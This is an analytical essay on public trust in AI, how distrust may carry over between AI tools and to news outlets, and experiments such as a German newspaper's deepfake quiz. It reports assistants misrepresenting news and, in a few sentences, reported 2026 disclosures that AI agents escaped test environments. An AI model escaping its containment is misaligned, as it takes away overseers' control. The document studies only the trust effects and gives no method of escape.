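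Gillespie and colleagues report that people worldwide make a similar distinction, trusting AI's technical ability to give useful output more than its safety, security and effect on society. This resembles the difference between competence trust and integrity trust, and it helps explain how someone can use a tool every day and still tell a pollster that they are wary of "AI".

### One attitude or many?

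Surveys show that people trust AI more for some jobs than for others. Everett and colleagues noted that people in the Melbourne survey trusted AI more in healthcare than in managing staff. Opinions of AI can also change differently from job to job. In Gallup's surveys comparing AI with people, Americans became less likely to think AI worse than people at driving and at giving medical advice, but their view of its hiring recommendations was essentially unchanged. AAA's surveys also found less fear of self-driving cars in 2025 than in 2023. If people applied a single opinion of AI's competence to every job, their view of AI in hiring should have improved too.

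Other opinions about AI have changed together. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in two areas of life.

| Area | More harm, 2025 | More harm, 2026 | More good, 2025 | More good, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day life | 44% | 55% | 38% | 34% |
| Education | 54% | 64% | 32% | 27% |

The share expecting harm rose by 11 points in one area and 10 in the other. Bad experiences with AI in schools could have made people more pessimistic about AI elsewhere, which would be carry-over. News about jobs or data centres could equally have worsened opinion of AI in general, raising both figures without either area affecting the other. A fall in the share with no opinion matches more than half of each rise, so many of the new pessimists may not have been optimists before.

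It might seem better to measure how far one person's trust in a chatbot predicts their trust in a medical AI. But this correlation can be high when there is no carry-over at all. Suppose each person's trust is the sum of a general attitude to technology and a separate opinion of the tool:

trust in the chatbot = general attitude + opinion of the chatbot

trust in the medical AI = general attitude + opinion of the medical AI

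If general attitudes vary between people as much as each of the separate opinions does, and the three are unrelated, the correlation between the two kinds of trust is 0.5. Now suppose the chatbot fails and everyone's trust in it falls by 20 points. A single survey taken afterward would still find a correlation of 0.5 whether trust in the medical AI stayed the same (no carry-over) or fell by 10 points for everyone (half the loss carried over), because subtracting the same number from everyone's score doesn't change how far each person is from the average.

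Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying attitudes behind many answers, has the same weakness because it starts from the same correlations. If it found one strong "trust in AI" factor, that would show that some people are generally more trusting than others.

The survey correlation describes how much users differ from one another, while r in the benchmark describes how uncertain one user is about what the tools have in common. The two are easy to confuse because both divide a common variance by a total, but the difference can matter a lot. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, most of the apparent carry-over between tasks disappeared when they compared each person with themselves.

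### Following the same people

By following the same people over time, a panel survey can show whether those who lose the most trust in their chatbot between January and June also lose the most trust in medical AI. A stable difference between optimists and sceptics couldn't explain that pattern, but news that affects some people's view of all AI could. Researchers would also need to ask what errors each person had met, in which tool, and how serious they were. The best evidence of carry-over would be a larger fall in trust in medical AI among people whose chatbot had failed them than among similar people whose chatbot had not.

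Even a panel could mislead if it only compared people who had encountered errors with people who had not. Heavy users encounter more errors because they ask more questions, and they also tend to trust AI more, so errors might appear to be associated with higher trust. Asking users what share of answers were wrong would help, although they can report only the mistakes they noticed.

Pew already has some of the data such a study needs. Its respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, which Serlin and Yorgason also used to follow individual Twitter users. Comparing the answers of people who responded to the question about concern and excitement in more than one year could show whether the total has stayed level since 2023 because opinions are settled or because many people changed their minds in opposite directions. It would not show whether errors caused any changes, because the question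 doesn't ask about them.

Surveys could also measure the effect of the autumn 2026 disclosures that AI agents had got out of test environments. Pew's June survey provides a baseline because it came before them, but a yearly question could miss a short dip in trust. After the Tempe crash, trust recovered within about a month. If concern is higher in 2027, it will also be hard to separate the effect of the disclosures from that of another year of worry about jobs.

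Morning Consult's tracking of individual companies is more promising. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes daily surveys in more than 40 countries that ask how far people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing". Researchers could use them to compare companies that disclosed an escape with companies that did not. If trust fell only for the companies that disclosed one, that would mean people had judged each company by its own conduct. If trust also fell for the others, but by less, that would be evidence that distrust carries over from one AI company to another, provided that trust in brands outside AI did not fall as well.

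Sample size limits what this comparison can detect. Morning Consult interviews between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country. The margin of error on a change between two months is about 5 points with 700 people and about 2 points with 5,000. If trust in the disclosing company fell by 8 points and a quarter of that drop carried over to its rival, trust in the rival would fall by 2 points, which would be easy to miss in monthly figures.

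The question also combines trust in a company's control of its technology with trust in its honesty. A company that reports an escape has failed to control its agents, but it has been more open than a company that hides its failures, as Cruise did when it didn't mention the dragging. Some people might trust the company less to contain its agents but more to tell the truth about them. A single question about doing "the right thing" could then show no change, even though both opinions had changed.

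## Trust in news and search when AI stands in between

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant why refuse collectors in Birmingham went on strike, and the answer includes a quotation with a link to a BBC article. If the reader finds out that the quotation is false, they may trust the assistant less, and may also trust the BBC less, although it never published those words. In that case, the loss of trust carries over from the tool to a source it names, rather than to another tool.

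### How often assistants get the news wrong

The false Birmingham quotation is a real example from the AI search tool Perplexity. It appears in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large international test of how assistants handle news, by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of four assistants. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own coverage where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, slant and separation of opinion from fact.

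The table shows how many of the 2,709 answers had a significant problem. A sourcing problem could be a missing source or a link to a page that did not support the claim.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind* (2025), gives 45% in its full title as how often assistants misrepresent the news. That is misleading, because the 45% includes correct answers that lacked a proper source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. The graders worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, and the EBU was pressing regulators to act, so a neutral panel might have been more lenient.

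Accuracy hardly differed between the assistants, each of which had significant problems in 18–22% of answers. A user who finds an inaccuracy in one assistant's news answers, such as an outdated fact, therefore has nearly as much reason to doubt the other three. If the user's guess about the average could easily be off by 15 points, and the assistants differ from one another by about 2, then r in the benchmark is 15² ÷ (15² + 2²), or 0.98. The same calculation gives an r of only 0.24 for sourcing, where the rates have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so a bad link from Gemini is mostly a reason to doubt Gemini. Four assistants are too few to estimate a spread well, but the contrast between accuracy and sourcing is large.

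More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named him as the current pope, though Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, which are the ones people most need to check.

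The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. Among answers that its own journalists graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The first round included paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

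These results are old, since the free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026. The nearest thing to an update is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The chatbots' answers to the 22 questions that staff graded by hand were often reliable, but they repeatedly gave outdated facts and presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact chose different questions and graded the answers differently, so comparing its results with the earlier ones doesn't measure progress.

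### Who gets the blame

In a BBC audience survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, according to the foreword to the EBU and BBC report. Respondents held both the AI company and the news outlet responsible.

The 42% figure comes from a hypothetical question. Respondents had to imagine noticing an error, though readers often miss errors in confidently worded summaries. They also had to predict their own reaction, and users of Twitter and TikTok predicted bigger changes in their behaviour than they later made. The figure is good evidence that many people think an outlet shares the blame for a summary that misstates its reporting, but it doesn't show how much trust outlets have lost.

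Some blame is reasonable, because a reader who finds a false claim credited to the BBC can't immediately tell whether the BBC or the AI got it wrong. If the two rarely err on the same claim, the chance that the outlet is at fault is roughly:

outlet's share of the blame = outlet's error rate ÷ (outlet's error rate + AI's error rate)

When an AI summary of a BBC story contains an error, a reader who thinks the BBC gets 1 claim in 100 wrong and the AI garbles 20 in 100 should put only about 5% of the blame on the BBC (1 ÷ 21). If the reader thinks the AI also errs just once in 100, they should divide the blame equally. Outlets therefore risk the most blame from readers who trust AI summaries. The same BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

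Researchers could replace the hypothetical question with an experiment. They would show all participants the same faulty summary, name the outlet for only half of them, reveal the error, and ask everyone how much they trusted that outlet. They could also test whether a link to the original article reduces any loss of trust.

Blaming an outlet is more reasonable when it chose the AI itself. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults, found that people held media brands directly responsible for how AI is used in media, though 63% looked to government and independent regulators to oversee it. Outlets can also increase trust in a tool. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, argues from survey results that the publishers an AI answer cites help make it plausible. If so, readers are more likely to believe a wrong answer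 when it cites a well-known outlet, and they can also blame that outlet when they discover the error.

### Apple's summaries and Google's AI Overviews

In December 2024, some iPhone owners received a false notification under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple's software had generated the claim when condensing several BBC notifications. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the feature for news apps. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* mentions the incident, including the suspension, as one of several cases in which AI summaries distorted the BBC's reporting.

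This is worse for an outlet than a chatbot error, because someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that software wrote the answer. An iPhone owner who did not realise that AI had rewritten the notification would in effect be treating the AI's error rate as zero, and under the formula the BBC would then get all of the blame.

Google's AI Overviews, which place an AI-written answer above the ordinary search results, also had an awkward start in the United States in May 2024. One answer, based on an old Reddit joke, told a user to mix glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. Another, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, recommended eating a small rock every day. Google responded by limiting the use of satire and posts by ordinary users. A sensible reader would blame Google for choosing these sources, since they were meant as jokes.

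There is no known before-and-after survey of trust for either case, so their effects are largely guesswork. Google certainly did not stop showing AI answers. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, in which 57% of people across nine countries had seen or used an AI answer in a search engine in the previous week. But that is poor evidence of trust, or even of reliance, because Google shows the answers to people who never asked for them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that Google turns AI Overviews off for certain news queries, particularly about breaking stories.

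### Labels and deepfakes

People may also start to doubt news in general once they know AI could have made it. One way to test this is to label a story as AI-made and see whether people believe it less.

In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false, and even when a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. It arose because people assumed AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

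Participants did not know which headlines were true, so doubting a true one because of its label could be reasonable if AI-written headlines are wrong more often than others. But participants misunderstood the label, since many newsrooms use AI to shorten or tidy a story that a journalist has checked.

Toff and Simon (2023) ran a similar experiment in the United States with real AI-generated articles. People judged news with an AI label to be less trustworthy, although they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. Listing an article's sources removed most of this loss. This looks more like a fall in integrity trust than in competence trust, since readers thought less of the publisher but not of the work. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted news more, so an outlet that labels its AI articles may lose the most trust among those readers.

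In 2020, in the best-known experiment on deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some versions ended before the part revealing that it was fake. Few people were fooled, but those who saw these deceptive versions were more often unsure whether the video was real, and people who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker, because the researchers randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty. People who already distrusted social media may have been slower to accept what they saw. The experiment also measured trust only in news on social media, where doubt is often sensible, not in newspapers or broadcasters.

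When fakes are rare, general doubt leads people to reject more genuine news than fake news. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons in spotting AI disinformation, notes that people meet misinformation online less often than commonly assumed, though they worry about it a lot. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 news items someone sees are fake, and a warning leads them to reject an extra 10% of everything. They will reject 2 more fakes and 98 more genuine items. A useful lesson has to improve truth discernment, the ability to tell true items from false ones, and not just make people more suspicious.

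### A quiz for newspaper readers

Greater suspicion may also change where people go for news. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested this with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers.

In February and March 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a short picture quiz, and 17,199 did, nearly all of them subscribers. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half saw similar news pictures, all real, and had to say which countries they were taken in. People got 28% of the questions right in the AI quiz, compared with 88% in the other. Everyone then answered questions about misinformation and trust. For about 6,000 readers, the researchers could also see visits to the newspaper's site and whether they kept their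 subscription.

Concern about misinformation was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the AI quiz, and trust was lower in every source the survey covered, including the newspaper itself. The table shows the average on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Source | Trust after the ordinary quiz | Loss after the AI quiz | Loss as a share of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.7% |
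| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | 0.049 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 12% |

All of these losses are tiny, between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. The last column shows that readers lost less than 1% of their trust in the sources they trusted most, but 6–12% of the little trust they had in the others.

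Visits rose even though trust fell. Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the comparison group, or about one extra visit every nine days. The gap then shrank, and after the first five days it was no longer statistically significant. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 4.1% of subscribers in the comparison group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of those who took the AI quiz. The proportional difference is large, but it amounts to fewer than 40 people, so its true size is uncertain.

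The quiz lowered trust in the newspaper and did not change how much people said they would pay for news. Its benefit appeared only in the records of behaviour, so a survey alone would have suggested that the quiz had hurt the newspaper slightly.

The quizzes differed in difficulty as well as subject. One group had just failed a hard test and the other had passed an easy one, and failing may itself make people want to read more. To check this, Campante and colleagues compared people who found the ordinary quiz hard with those who found it easy, and found no difference in their behaviour. But few people found that quiz hard, and difficulty was not randomly assigned. The warning also came from the newspaper itself, which may have persuaded readers that its journalists know how to catch fakes. A warning from the government or a technology company might not have helped the newspaper. The researchers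 could track visits only to this newspaper's site, so they could not tell whether readers also went to other trusted outlets more.

The changes in attitude seem to have faded. In a follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, the AI quiz had no detectable effect on concern or on trust in any source. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect on concern close to the size of the original one.

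A larger experiment should give a more precise estimate of the effect on behaviour. Campante and colleagues' *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) registers a trial with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. A third received an article with a quiz on spotting fake videos, a third received a different article, and a third received no email. At this size, the trial could detect a change in cancellations less than a third as large as the one in the first experiment. It ended in October 2025, but its registration does not yet include results.

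### Trust in news and in AI answers since 2024

The Reuters Institute runs two yearly surveys that help show whether AI is eroding trust in news outside experiments. One covers generative AI in six countries (nine in 2026). The other, the Digital News Report, covers news habits in nearly 50 countries.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI weekly (six countries) | 18% | 34% | 51% |
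| Use it weekly to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Use it weekly to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Trust most news most of the time (Digital News Report) | 40% | 40% | 37% |

*News trends for 2025* (Tobitt, 2025) is the source of the 2024 and 2025 figures for trust in news, and describes a third year without change. Trust then fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since 2015. Advanced Television presents the drop alongside the growing use of chatbots for news, but the timing gives little reason to connect them, because use of AI for news doubled between 2024 and 2025 while trust stayed the same.

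Also, only about 10% of people surveyed for the Digital News Report used chatbots for news each week in 2026. If their experiences explained the whole three-point fall in trust, three in ten of them would have had to stop trusting the news within a year. Many more people see AI answers in search engines or hear about fakes, so AI could still have contributed in other ways.

The trend in trust in AI answers is harder to establish than the trend in use, but the 2026 surveys show who trusts them. In the Digital News Report, 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots. The figure was 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. These percentages are consistent only if about one person in nine is a user, so "users" must mean people who get news from chatbots, not the much larger group who use chatbots for anything.

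Simon reports much higher trust in a group that should be similar. In the nine-country survey, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions. The difference may be because the two surveys covered different countries, or because people trust answers they have received themselves more than "news from AI chatbots" in general. Here too, trust among users may be high only because people who trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

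When asked why they used AI, 64% of users chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% chose more reliable information than they could get elsewhere. People who use AI for information also say they have cut back on search engines more than on news. Search engines could therefore lose users to chatbots even if those users still trust them.

### When doubt spreads and when it sends people back

Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's media director, warned in its press release about the 2025 study that when people don't know what to trust, "they end up trusting nothing at all". The subscribers in the German experiment did not react that way. Campante and colleagues explain why with a model in which readers want accurate information and compare sources. In it, AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can screen many of them out, so its reliability falls more slowly than that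 of the alternatives.

Suppose a reader thinks that 5% of a newspaper's stories and 30% of the posts in a social media feed are false, and better fakes then raise those figures to 7% and 45%. The reader trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 25 percentage points to 38, which is a good reason to read it more. If the newspaper could not screen out fakes and its figure also rose by 15 points, to 20%, its advantage would stay at 25 points. The reader would trust both less and have no new reason to prefer the newspaper.

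Doubt helps a trusted source only if people already have one and believe it can spot misinformation they can't. Nearly everyone in the experiment did, with average trust in the newspaper close to the maximum. Even so, only the heavy readers visited more. Light readers became just as worried about misinformation, but their visits did not change. In the general population, where just over a third trust most news, the same warning could easily leave many people with more doubt and no source they trust to resolve it.

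The Global Investigative Journalism Network reports that in 2025, 38% of people said they would check a suspicious claim with a news source they trusted, 25% with a fact-checking site and 9% with an AI chatbot. But in 2026, a third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is.

Going back to a trusted outlet also works only if people reach the outlet itself. Across 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of all people) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Those who did click were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the story. These answers are self-reported and probably overstate how often people check. For readers who never click, an outlet's apparent error rate is roughly its own plus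 the assistant's. A newspaper that is wrong 5% of the time, read through an assistant that garbles another 20%, looks wrong about a quarter of the time and loses most of its advantage over the social media feed.
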